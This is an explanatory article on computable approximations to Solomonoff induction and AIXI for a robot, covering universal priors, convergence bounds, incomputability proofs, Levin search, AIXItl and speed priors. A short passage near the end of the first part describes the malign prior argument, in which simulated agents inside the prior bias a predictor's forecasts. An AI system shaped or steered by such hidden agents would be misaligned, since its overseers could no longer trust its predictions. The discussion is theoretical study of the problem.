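# Can a physical robot run Solomonoff induction? Computable approximations and the malign prior argument

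## What Solomonoff induction is and what a robot would need from it

Solomonoff induction is a method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and averages their forecasts. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed calculating the probability of a sequence from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print it, but offered few rigorous results. Leonid Levin supplied a rigorous framework at the start of the 1970s.

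Researchers still disagree about what Solomonoff induction achieves. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that it solves the problem of inductive inference, which is how to reason from observed cases to unobserved ones. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that there can be no universal prediction method and doubts that the theory gives designers of learning systems much guidance. Both sides accept that no computer can run the method in full, so a robot would have to use a computable approximation.

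A simple example is a robot with one bump sensor, a switch on its front edge that reads 1 when pressed and 0 otherwise. Each tick of the clock adds one bit to the string of readings, and the robot's task is to assign a probability to the next bit before it arrives. The same setup covers richer sensors, because a camera image or a joint angle is a longer run of bits, which the robot can forecast one bit at a time, multiplying the probabilities. The robot has to do this on a chip with a fixed amount of memory and in time to act on the forecast. A controller that runs a hundred times a second leaves ten milliseconds for each forecast.

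### Programs, lengths and the universal prior

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an unlimited tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it. Here, a program is a string of bits on the input tape, and its length is the number of bits.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program p that makes a chosen universal machine U print x:

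K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. The 9s have low complexity because a one-line loop can print them, whereas a program that prints the random digits has to contain them.

Sensor streams have no fixed end, so the theory uses a monotone machine, which reads its program from left to right, writes output as it goes and never erases what it has written. The universal prior gives a string x the probability

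M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over the programs p whose output on U begins with x.

The sum includes only minimal programs, those that would no longer print x if they lost bits from the end. Otherwise the same program would be counted again for every way of adding useless bits to its end.

The weight 2^(−length) is the probability that fair coin flips produce a particular program at the start of the input tape. A 6-bit program, for example, has probability 2^(−6), or 1/64, and each additional bit halves the probability. M(x) is therefore the probability that the machine, given random coin flips as input, prints something that begins with x.

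To forecast, the robot asks what share of the surviving weight goes on to print each possible next bit. After readings x, the probability of a next bit b is

M(xb) / M(x).

Suppose the bump sensor has read 0101, and only two programs have output that begins this way. Their lengths here are invented for the example. "Repeat 01" is 6 bits long, so its weight is 2^(−6), or 32/2048. "0101, then all 1s" is 11 bits long, so its weight is 2^(−11), or 1/2048. M(0101) is the sum of the two weights, 33/2048. Only the 11-bit program prints a 1 next, so the probability that the next bit is 1 is 1/33, about 3 per cent.

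If the next reading is 0, it rules out the 11-bit program. If it is 1, perhaps because the robot is stuck against a wall, it rules out "repeat 01", and the forecast is 1 from then on. One reading can overturn odds of 32 to 1 because a deterministic program loses all its weight at its first mistake. In the full sum, other programs always remain, so no forecast reaches exactly 0 or 1.

### The same prior as a mixture of models

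Real switches sometimes give wrong readings, and a single wrong reading would refute the hypothesis "repeat 01". The universal prior has a second form that can handle such errors because its hypotheses are probabilistic.

Any useful program for a universal machine starts with a header that picks out a machine to imitate, and the remaining bits go to that machine as its input. When coin flips supply the tape, a given header of h bits turns up with probability 2^(−h), and everything after it is still noise. The chance that U prints x is then the chance of each header, times the chance that the corresponding machine prints x from noise, added up over all headers:

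M(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

ν(x) is the chance that a given machine prints x when fed noise, and w(ν) is the total weight of the headers that lead to ν. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* proves the equality along these lines. One header might describe a switch that alternates but is misread one time in twenty, and the noise after the header determines which readings are wrong.

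Each ν in the sum is a lower semicomputable semimeasure. Under an ordinary probability measure, the probability of x equals the probability of x0 plus that of x1, but under a semimeasure the two can add up to less. The shortfall comes from programs that print x and then run forever without printing anything more. If we add to the bump-sensor example an 8-bit program that prints 0101 and then nothing more, its weight is 8/2048, and the forecast becomes 32/41 for a 0, 1/41 for a 1, and 8/41 for neither.

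"Lower semicomputable" means that some program can approach ν(x) from below with estimates that never decrease, though there is no way to know how close they are. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a lemma by Wood and colleagues that monotone machines correspond directly to these semimeasures, so the mixture includes all of them. Many texts choose the weights directly. For example, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists all the semimeasures and gives the i-th one the weight 2^(−K(i)). The resulting prior agrees with the coin-flip version up to a constant factor.

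In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) suggest that a robot could read the missing 8/41 as either a chance that the stream ends or a defect of the predictor. They point out that nobody can simply filter out the hypotheses that lose probability, because no procedure can determine which programs compute true measures. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device, and asks why anyone who took the end of the stream seriously would not encode it in the stream. A robot could, for instance, reserve a bit pattern for "sensor dead".

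### Dominance and the regret bound

A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. For every model ν in the mixture and every string x, therefore,

M(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x).

This property is dominance, and the main guarantees follow from it.

Score each forecast by log loss: a predictor that gave probability p to the bit that arrived pays −log₂ p bits. A certain and correct forecast costs nothing, a 50 per cent forecast costs 1 bit, and a forecast of 1/33 for the thing that happens costs about 5 bits. Successive forecasts multiply to the probability of the whole string, so their losses add up to −log₂ M(x). The extra loss of M over a rival ν, its regret, is

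log₂ ( ν(x) / M(x) ) ≤ −log₂ w(ν),

where the inequality is dominance rearranged. A model with prior weight 2^(−6) can beat the mixture by 6 bits in total and no more.

The bump sensor example reaches this limit exactly. If the readings alternate forever, "repeat 01" has zero log loss. The mixture's log loss is about 5.96 bits over the first four readings and 0.04 bits on the fifth, as the readings rule out programs with other outputs, and zero afterwards.

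Sterkenburg stresses that the bound holds on every sequence, whatever produced it. The bound also does not grow with time, so a robot that has run for a year has lost no more to its best model than the prior weight allowed on the first day. The proof works for any countable class of models, including small ones. A robot that mixes 1,024 models with equal weights will trail the best of them by at most 10 bits, but it may still predict badly if the best of them is bad. Using the full class ensures that the mixture contains a good model whenever a computable one exists.

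The derivation works for any positive weights, whether or not they favor short programs. Sterkenburg argues on this ground that universal dominance makes the method reliable and that a preference for simplicity has no clear role. Rathmanner and Hutter think the method does justify Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations deserve preference. They start from equal weights for all programs of some great length. A shorter program then gets more weight because it appears many times, once for each way of padding it out. Sterkenburg replies that other kinds of noise on the input tape generate the same family of priors without any such link to length. He is right as far as the guarantee goes, but its size still depends on the weights. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains that weights of 2^(−K) give bounds at least as good, up to a constant, as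 any other lower semicomputable choice.

### Convergence to the true source

Regret compares the mixture with its rivals. Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* came 14 years after his original theory, compares it with the truth. Suppose that a computable measure μ generates the stream: a rule, possibly with chance in it, whose probabilities a program can calculate. At each step, take the gap between M's probability for an outcome and μ's, and square it. Average this over the streams that μ might generate, then add up the results over all time. Rathmanner and Hutter, who count the gaps for both outcomes, give the total as less than

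K(μ) ln 2 + a constant.

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* counts the gap for only one outcome, so its figure is half as large. The total is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

The proof uses KL divergence, the expected extra log loss from using M when μ is correct. At each step, the squared error is at most the KL divergence of that step. These divergences add up to the KL divergence over the whole string, which dominance bounds by ln(1/w(μ)), or K(μ) ln 2 when the weight is 2^(−K(μ)). *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a shorter proof for deterministic sources. If M assigns probability p to the correct bit, the shortfall 1 − p is at most −ln p, so the sum of the shortfalls is at most the total log loss.

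If the robot's surroundings and sensor take 1,000 bits to describe, the one-outcome total is at most 347. Each forecast that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to that total, so the robot should expect no more than about 35,000 such forecasts in total. At a hundred readings a second, they amount to less than six minutes of readings.

The theorem does not determine when those six minutes occur. The robot might predict well for a month in one corridor and make most of its errors on the day it first meets a staircase. Rathmanner and Hutter also give a bound on the remaining errors, which depends on K(μ|x), the length of the shortest description of the source μ for someone who already has the record x. Their example is a stream that repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits. At the start, the error bound is on the order of a million. After the whole image has been shown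 once, the bound falls to a small number, because "repeat what you have just seen" is a short program.

The theorem also assumes that the source is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter think this covers essentially any physical system, while Sterkenburg calls the assumption hard to evaluate. The assumption matters less than it might seem, because Rathmanner and Hutter show that if any computable predictor does well on an incomputable source, M does well on it too, and a robot's designers could only have installed a computable predictor.

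### The choice of universal machine

Program lengths depend on the machine that runs the programs. Suppose that on another universal machine the two lengths in the bump-sensor example are swapped, so that "0101, then all 1s" takes 6 bits and "repeat 01" takes 11. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then 32/33, so the same data now give the opposite forecast.

If one machine can run another's programs using an interpreter c bits long, a string's complexity on the first machine is at most c bits greater than on the second. The regret bound also worsens by at most c bits. Because c does not grow with the data, it hardly matters over millions of readings, but it can determine the prediction when there are only four. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any short record and any finite continuation, someone can find a universal machine that predicts that continuation.

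They suggest two ways to limit the damage. One is to insist on a "natural" machine, without elaborate strings built into it, though they admit that no rigorous definition of "natural" exists. The other is to put background knowledge in front of the data. A new robot could start with the logs of earlier robots, so its record is never short. I expect an engineer would find the logs more useful, but someone would still have to choose which logs to include.

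Rathmanner and Hutter add that the forecasts become independent of the machine as the record grows. The convergence theorem supports this when the source is computable, because the forecasts of every version of the predictor then converge to the same true probabilities with probability 1. The theorem does not cover every individual stream, however, and Sterkenburg notes that for any two versions there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. For a robot with a short record, the choice of machine is a substantive assumption about the world it will meet.

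### Acting on forecasts, and trusting them

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. It predicts with a universal prior over environments and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI is incomputable.

According to the malign prior argument, some programs in the sum may simulate worlds containing agents who might have reasons to predict the robot's data well. Once the program simulating them had gained enough weight, these agents could bias the few forecasts they cared about.

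## Proofs that no computer can run it

In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper appeared, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no computer program can learn every pattern that a computer program can generate. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formula for how strongly any evidence supports any prediction, which he called the "degree of confirmation". Sterkenburg writes in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam treated such a formula as the design for a learning machine and set two conditions for it. The machine should learn any computable pattern, meaning that from some point on it gives every correct next bit a probability above one half. It should also be computable, or nobody could build it. Putnam proved that no machine meets both conditions. Solomonoff induction meets the first, so it is not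 computable.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Take any predictor that a computer can run. Before each reading, calculate the probabilities it gives to 0 and 1. These add up to 1, so at least one of the two bits has a probability no higher than one half. Make that bit the next reading, and repeat.

A program can do all of this by running the predictor and comparing two numbers, so the resulting sequence is computable. Yet the predictor never assigns a probability above one half to the bit that arrives, so it incurs at least 1 bit of log loss on every reading. The program that generates the sequence could predict it with no loss.

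Laplace's rule of succession makes a small test case. After n readings of which k were 1s, the rule gives the next reading a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1. The construction goes as follows, with ties broken in favour of 0:

| Readings so far | Probability of a 1 | Next reading |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 (tie) |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 (tie) |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 (tie) |

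The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is 010101..., the bump sensor's alternating pattern. The rule's probability for each 1 rises from 1/3 to 2/5 to 3/7 but never reaches one half. After 100 readings the rule has lost about 103 bits, slightly more than the 100 bits it would have lost by giving every reading a probability of one half. It fails because it counts the 1s and ignores their order.

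Mixing the rule equally with the program "repeat 01" does not fix it, because the same construction then produces 10 followed by 01 forever. The opening 1 rules out "repeat 01", leaving only Laplace's rule to predict the rest. Every further repair gives another computable predictor, which has its own defeating sequence. Random choices do not help either. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018), the sequence generator simulates a randomised predictor for long enough to estimate its probabilities, then picks the bit the predictor is least likely to output.

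A robot would seldom meet an adversary that builds a sequence this way, because the adversary has to calculate what the robot will predict. Another robot with a copy of its software could do it. But a switch that alternates can produce the sequence in the Laplace example without any adversary.

Putnam thought that scientists escape the problem by accepting the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data so far and moving to the next when it fails. This method finds any true computable hypothesis that somebody eventually proposes. Sterkenburg, following an earlier analysis by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that the method's success depends entirely on the proposals. No program can generate a stream of proposals that includes every computable hypothesis, so the method as a whole is either incomplete or incomputable. A mixture predictor that received new hypotheses from outside would do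 just as well. A robot whose engineers keep adding models also depends on outside proposals, so the engineers are part of its learning method.

### How Solomonoff and Levin tried to escape

The obvious candidate for a universal predictor is a mixture of all computable probability measures. Solomonoff considered it in 1964 and noted that it was incomputable. This is because no program can list the measures in the mixture.

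The same difficulty arises with ordinary functions. Suppose a program could list every computable function, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, that returns a whole number for every whole number it is given. Let g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Then g is also such a function, so it should be on the list, but it differs from each fₙ at n. No such program can therefore exist. This is called a diagonal argument because, if each function's values fill one row of a table, g is made by adding 1 to each entry on the diagonal.

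The contradiction disappears if the list may include functions that sometimes run forever. If fₙ(n) never returns an answer, neither does g(n), so g can be on the list. A program can easily list all programs, including those that sometimes run forever. Levin did the same for probabilities by admitting all lower semicomputable semimeasures, including those that lose probability when a program stops printing. M belongs to this wider class and dominates every other member. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length) for each program once it has printed x.

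In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use Putnam's construction to prove that M itself is incomputable. If a computer could calculate M, it could build a sequence by always choosing a next bit that has probability at most one half under M. The first t bits would then have probability at most 2^(−t). But some program would print this sequence, and if that program's weight is 2^(−1000), dominance keeps the probability of every opening stretch under M at or above 2^(−1000). These bounds contradict each other at 1,001 bits.

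### Why the forecasts are harder than the prior

A robot needs forecasts, and a forecast is the ratio M(xb)/M(x). The computer's estimates of M(xb) and M(x) both rise as it finds more programs, so its estimate of the ratio can rise or fall.

Suppose the bump sensor has read 0101 and the robot wants the probability that the next bit is 1. The program lengths are again invented. The 11-bit program "0101, then all 1s" happens to finish first, and the estimate is 1. Then the robot finds the 6-bit program "repeat 01", and the estimate drops to 1/33. An 8-bit program that prints 0101 and nothing more lowers it to 1/41. A million steps later, a slow 7-bit program prints 01011, and the estimate jumps to 17/57, about 30 per cent, which the robot could not have predicted from the first three estimates.

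Leike and Hutter proved that no program can approximate M's forecasts from below, meaning with estimates that only rise toward the true value. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose such a program exists. Start a sequence with 1s, and after each one, use the program to estimate M's probability that the next symbol is also 1. Because "all 1s" is a computable pattern, M's probability for another 1 approaches 1, so some estimate eventually passes one half. The true probability is at least as high as the estimate, so it is above one half too. At that point write a 0, then return to 1s until an estimate passes one half again, write another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, but M gives a 1 a probability above one half just before every 0. Its forecasts therefore never converge to the correct ones, which contradicts M's convergence on computable sequences.

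This proof needs estimates that never fall, but the forecast is only limit-computable, which means its estimates may rise and fall before settling on the right value. Leike and Hutter compare such a calculation to an anytime algorithm, which can give a preliminary answer whenever someone stops it. No program can attach a reliable and shrinking margin of error to these answers, because running it until the margin was small would compute the forecast.

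A robot with ten milliseconds per forecast has to stop calculating at some point. Sterkenburg observes that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the calculation and the rule together form a computable predictor, to which Putnam's argument applies. The robot's chip cannot carry out a rule that isn't computable.

### Where AIXI stands

Logicians sort incomputable problems into levels, called the arithmetical hierarchy. A machine can solve problems one level up if it can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers the halting problem (whether a given program ever finishes) for machines of the level below. An ordinary computer can approach limit-computable quantities but nothing higher in the hierarchy. Leike and Hutter place the ideal predictor and the ideal agent as follows.

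| Quantity | Level |
|---|---|
| M(x) | Approachable from below, not computable |
| M's forecast of the next bit | Limit-computable, approachable neither from below nor from above |
| The same forecast without the programs that stop printing | Not limit-computable on at least some universal machines |
| An AIXI action within a small margin of the best | Limit-computable for a fixed lifetime, not computable on at least some universal machines |
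| AIXI's exact best action | Not computable on any universal machine |

The third row concerns the probability missing from semimeasures, whose forecasts can add up to less than 1. Rescaling the forecasts to add up to 1 keeps them limit-computable, but deleting the programs that cause the shortfall may not.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves by contradiction that AIXI is incomputable. Suppose a program could calculate every action AIXI takes. A second program could then simulate a world that runs the first program, gives the agent no reward as long as it takes the calculated actions, and gives a reward of 1 at every step after its first departure from them. This world is computable, so it has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. As the rewards stay at zero, AIXI learns to expect zero, and its expected future value falls below w. But everything observed so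 far fits this world, so its weight is still at least w, and in it a departure would earn a reward of 1 at every later step. Departing is therefore worth at least w. AIXI takes the most valuable action, so it would depart, which contradicts the assumption that the first program calculates its every action.

Exact optimality is also difficult because two actions may have equal value, and no finite calculation can confirm the tie. Accepting an action within a small margin of the best avoids this. When the future is unlimited, Hutter's original definition creates another problem because it counts rewards only in futures that never end. An agent using it would choose a tiny reward and continued existence over a large reward followed by the end of the world. Leike and Hutter count all rewards instead, which makes the near-optimal agent limit-computable even with an unlimited future. They write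 in their abstract, without qualification, that AIXI is not limit-computable, but the supporting theorem concerns the original definition on a specially constructed universal machine.

If the agent knows its environment, and the environment is a computable measure, the agent can compute a near-optimal action. The incomputability comes from the mixture over all environments, not from planning.

Using sentences instead of programs as hypotheses makes the problem worse. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines probabilities over a language that contains arithmetic, which scientific hypotheses seem to need. In Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. A definition of these probabilities within arithmetic would therefore also define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no such definition exists.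 This places the probabilities outside the arithmetical hierarchy altogether. When Mercier and colleagues base the probabilities on what is provable instead of what is true, some of them fall within the hierarchy, but none are computable.

### Strong predictors must be complex

Under Putnam's argument, a program can still learn many patterns, as long as it misses some. Legg asks how large a program has to be to learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n. His predictors output a single guess for the next bit, and they learn a sequence if they make only finitely many errors on it. He gives them unlimited time, memory and data.

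Every such predictor gets some sequence wrong at every step. A program for that sequence needs only the predictor's code and a short instruction to flip each output, so the sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor. If the predictor's complexity were much less than n, this sequence would be among those it was supposed to learn, so the predictor's complexity must be roughly n or more.

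Predictors of about that size do exist. Legg's construction stores one number, h, which is how many programs of up to n bits print forever. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed a bit at that position, then copies the bit from one whose earlier output matches the sequence so far. It needs h to determine when to stop waiting for slow programs. For n = 1,000, storing h takes about 1,021 bits. No program can calculate h from n, so h would have to be supplied from outside. If such a program existed, the predictor could store n instead, in far fewer bits, and would be simpler than the lower bound permits.

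Legg also proves that, for any given consistent formal system, there is a value of n beyond which no proof in the system can show that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. The argument uses a program that searches the system's proofs for one showing this about some predictor, then prints that predictor. The program is short, since it needs little more than the axioms and the number n. But the printed predictor would have a complexity of at least about n, and for large n a short program cannot print anything so complex. The system therefore contains no such proof for large n, even though the predictors exist. Legg puts the threshold at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and machine, but does not derive the figure.

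A thousand bits is 125 bytes, so a robot can easily store a predictor of this complexity. It is hard to find the right bits and to know that they are right. Legg infers that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. Engineers can still prove weaker results about a complex program, such as a regret bound against a stated list of models.

### Whether physics offers a way out

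All these proofs concern Turing machines, but a robot is a physical object. A hypercomputer, a device that computes something no Turing machine can, might run Solomonoff induction if it could solve the halting problem. Whether M(x) exceeds a given number is a halting question, because a program can add up weights and stop once the total passes that number. Ten such answers determine M(x) to within 1/1024, and more answers give whatever precision a forecast needs.

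Diagonal arguments do not rule out this device. Ord and Kieu show in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that a contradiction arises only if a type of machine computes its own diagonal function. A hypercomputer that answers questions about Turing machines is not itself a Turing machine, so it can compute their diagonal function without contradiction.

The obstacle is physical, because the device must determine in a finite time what a program would do over an unlimited number of steps. One imagined design would fit infinitely many steps into one second by taking half a second for the first step, a quarter for the next, and so on. The hundredth step would have to take less than 10^(−30) seconds, and nobody has built such a machine.

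According to the physical Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical process does. The original Church-Turing thesis covers only procedures that a person could follow by rote. If the physical thesis is true, a robot is a computable predictor whatever its hardware, and Putnam's argument applies to the whole robot.

If the universe were computable, the true source of the robot's readings would be in M's class and the convergence theorem would hold, but M would still be uncomputable. Simulating the source means running one program, whereas M depends on what all programs eventually print. For example, the alternating switch has a source only a few bits long, but forecasting it with M still requires knowing whether some slow program will eventually print 01011.

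If the physical thesis is false and hypercomputers are possible, the robot might carry one, but other hypercomputers could then generate its readings, and the convergence theorem would no longer cover those readings. Sterkenburg notes that the diagonal proof also works for predictors with a halting oracle, so each one fails on some sequence computable with the same oracle. The same happens at every higher level of the hierarchy.

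### Prediction over narrower classes

One of Putnam's examples was a sequence in which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted only laws of finite span, in which the next outcome depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. Sterkenburg reports that Putnam was not persuaded, since scientists could discover the prime-number law if it held.

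For a robot, Carnap's restriction is useful. The alternating pattern has a span of one reading, and Laplace's rule can learn it by keeping separate counts of what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. On 010101... this version loses about 12 bits over the first 100 readings, compared with 103 for the original. Because it is computable, it still fails on some other sequence. Sterkenburg notes that for any computable pattern, there is a computable mixture that includes the pattern and will learn it. The proofs rule out only a single computable mixture that learns every computable pattern.

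Legg's paper describes a much wider class of sequences that one short program can learn. A sequence belongs to this class if some program reaches its n-th bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all but finitely many n. For a robot that takes a hundred readings a second, this limit exceeds 2^100 steps after the first second. The robot's surroundings produce the readings in real time, so the readings probably fall within this class, provided that a computer could simulate the surroundings with at most an exponential slowdown.

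After n readings, the program that learns this class runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and copies the first that matches the record. The robot has taken 50 readings half a second after it starts, and a single forecast then takes about 2^102 steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need about 160,000 years to make that forecast.

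## Designs that limit program length and running time

A predictor becomes computable once its designer fixes how long a program may be and how long it may run. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) point out in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* that Solomonoff suggested a time limit in 1964. Researchers have since turned the idea into several algorithms and proved what each achieves. In most of them, each extra bit of program length doubles the computation needed for a forecast.

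### Running every short program

The simplest design is truncation. Choose a limit of L bits and a limit of T steps, and then:

1. Write out every possible input tape of L bits. There are 2^L of them.
2. Run the universal machine on each tape for T steps.
3. Throw out every tape whose output does not begin with the record so far.
4. Give each possible next bit a probability equal to the share of the remaining tapes that print it.

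Counting tapes in this way gives each program its usual weight of 2^(−length).

A forecast takes 2^L · T steps. The times below are for T = 1,000,000 and a machine that performs 10^15 steps a second.

| L (bits) | Time for one forecast |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 millisecond |
| 30 | 1 second |
| 40 | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 13 days |
| 60 | 37 years |

A controller with ten milliseconds per forecast can use an L of at most 23 bits. A year of calculation would raise that limit only to 54. Thirty bits can encode fewer than four characters of ordinary text, so what a 30-bit program can do depends heavily on what the designer built into the universal machine.

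The truncated mixture still dominates every program within the limits. If a 25-bit program prints the record within the time limit, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that program's by at most 25 bits, however long the record gets. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* applies the same truncation to agents. Its bounded mixture dominates every environment within the limits, but the agent needs 2^L times as much computation as one built for a single known environment.

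The four steps need two changes before a robot could use them. One is to use the second form of the prior, the mixture of probabilistic models, because otherwise the tape has to supply the noise in the readings. A switch that is wrong one time in twenty adds about 0.29 bits of noise per reading, so a 30-bit tape runs out after about a hundred readings, or one second. The other change is to make T a limit on steps per reading instead of total steps. A machine prints at most one bit per step, so with a million steps in total no program can match a record of more than a million readings, which the robot reaches in under three hours. With a limit per reading, the robot has to store every program in its paused state. At a kilobyte each, the billion programs for L = 30 fill a terabyte.

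### Levin search

Truncation gives every program the same number of steps, and the designer has to guess that number in advance. Leonid Levin's search method, published in 1973, avoids the guess. It looks for a program that reproduces the record and gives each program of l bits a share 2^(−l) of the computing time. An l-bit program that needs t steps then finishes after about t · 2^l steps in total. For example, a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps finishes after about a billion steps in total.

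*Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes a schedule for testing candidate programs on an ordinary computer. The schedule sets a total time limit, runs each candidate for its share of that time, and doubles the limit if none succeeds. Restarting at most doubles the total time.

The logarithm of t · 2^l gives a measure of complexity that counts time as well as length:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ t(p, x) },

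where t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p needs to print x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. A 10-bit program that runs for a million steps and a 20-bit program that runs for a thousand both score about 30.

Filan, Hutter and Leike calculate in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) that running every computation with a score of up to k takes 2^(k+1) · (k − 1) + 2 steps. On the machine above, ten milliseconds is enough for k = 37. That includes 17-bit programs that run for a million steps and 27-bit programs that run for a thousand. Truncation with T at a million reached 23 bits in the same time, but it missed all longer programs, including those that finish quickly.

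Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, stresses that Levin search needs a fast way to check each candidate. Checking a program against past readings is easy, but several programs may match them and disagree about the next reading, and the search stops at the first match. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* suggests letting the search continue, because a more probable program may need more time. Noise also slows the search. A hundred readings from the faulty switch add about 29 bits to any program that reproduces them exactly, which multiplies the search time by about half a billion.

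### Hutter's fastest algorithm

The factor 2^l multiplies the running time of the program that Levin search finds. Hutter's algorithm replaces that factor with a fixed amount of added time. It takes a formal specification of a problem and runs three processes in parallel.

- The first, with 10 per cent of the computing time, lists all proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program p meets the specification and finishes within some time bound t_p(x) on input x.
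- The second, also with 10 per cent, calculates these time bounds for the input at hand and notes the program with the lowest one.
- The third, with 80 per cent, runs the best program so far for k steps. If it does not finish, k doubles and the process starts again with whichever program is then the best.

For any program p that has such a proof, Hutter shows that the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c,

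where d and c depend on p but not on x. On large inputs, the algorithm is therefore about five times slower than the fastest program anyone could prove correct, even if nobody has discovered that program. The restriction to proofs has a purpose. Manuel Blum showed that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and faster ones, and Hutter avoids this difficulty by ignoring programs without a proof.

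The constant c is about 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits, times further factors. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, c is more than 10^302 steps. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous".

The algorithm cannot make Solomonoff induction computable, because no program calculates M and so the first process has nothing to find. It could be given the truncated mixture as its specification instead. If a shortcut with a proof could produce the forecast for L = 50 in one second rather than 13 days, the algorithm would eventually find it, but the robot would first have to wait through the constant term in the algorithm's running time. Hutter also says that his theorem does not help with poorly specified problems, and "predict well in this building" is poorly specified until somebody writes down a class of models.

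### AIXItl and the physical limit

AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, uses a proof search to rank candidate programs and choose actions. It needs this because a robot that acts sees only the result of the action it took, not the reward that other actions would have brought, so it can't compare programs by their past accuracy as a robot that only predicts could.

AIXItl chooses among candidate programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it will collect. Because a program could output any number as its estimate, AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs with a proof that their estimates never exceed the value AIXI's prior gives them. In every cycle, it runs the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

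AIXItl limits the policies, whereas truncation limits the environments. It still judges its policies by the full universal prior, through what can be proved about it. By that measure, it does at least as well as any single candidate policy with provably valid estimates. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains the appeal. AI research generally assumes that some program of reasonable size and speed can behave intelligently, and AIXItl would match such a program without anyone having to write it, provided the program could also produce provably valid estimates.

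*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* estimates that each AIXItl cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps, the same as truncation. A one-time proof search adds about 2^P · P² steps for proofs of up to P bits, or about 10^307 steps for P = 1,000. AIXItl also fails in ways unrelated to speed when its computer is part of a physical body.

Faster hardware would change these figures very little, because doubling the computation adds only one bit to the maximum program length. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd estimates that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations in its history. Since 2^398 is just under 10^120, that would be enough to run every program of up to 398 bits for one step each, or every program of up to 378 bits for a million steps each.

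Four hundred bits is 50 bytes, which is shorter than the control program in a cheap toy. The limit applies to any method that runs its programs one at a time. A method that handles many hypotheses in one calculation can avoid the limit, but only if its class of hypotheses has enough structure to allow such a calculation.

### Speed priors

In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber combined ideas from Levin search, which ends with one program, and from mixtures, which keep every program that fits the data. His speed prior gives programs less weight the longer they are and the longer they run. He wanted a prior that a computer could calculate, and researchers have since also discussed such penalties as a defence against malign hypotheses.

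Filan and colleagues study his prior, S_Fast, alongside a variant of their own called S_Kt:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / t(p, x), summed over the programs p that print x.

Up to a constant factor, S_Fast differs only in counting the length twice, so the weight is 2^(−2·length(p)) / t(p, x). Under both priors, the strings that take more than t steps to produce have a total probability of at most about 1/t.

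In the bump-sensor example, after the readings 0101, a slow 7-bit program that took a million steps to print anything raised M's probability of a 1 from 1/41 to 17/57. If the quick programs take ten steps each, the slow program's weight relative to theirs is 100,000 times smaller under S_Kt than under M, and the probability of a 1 stays at about 1/41.

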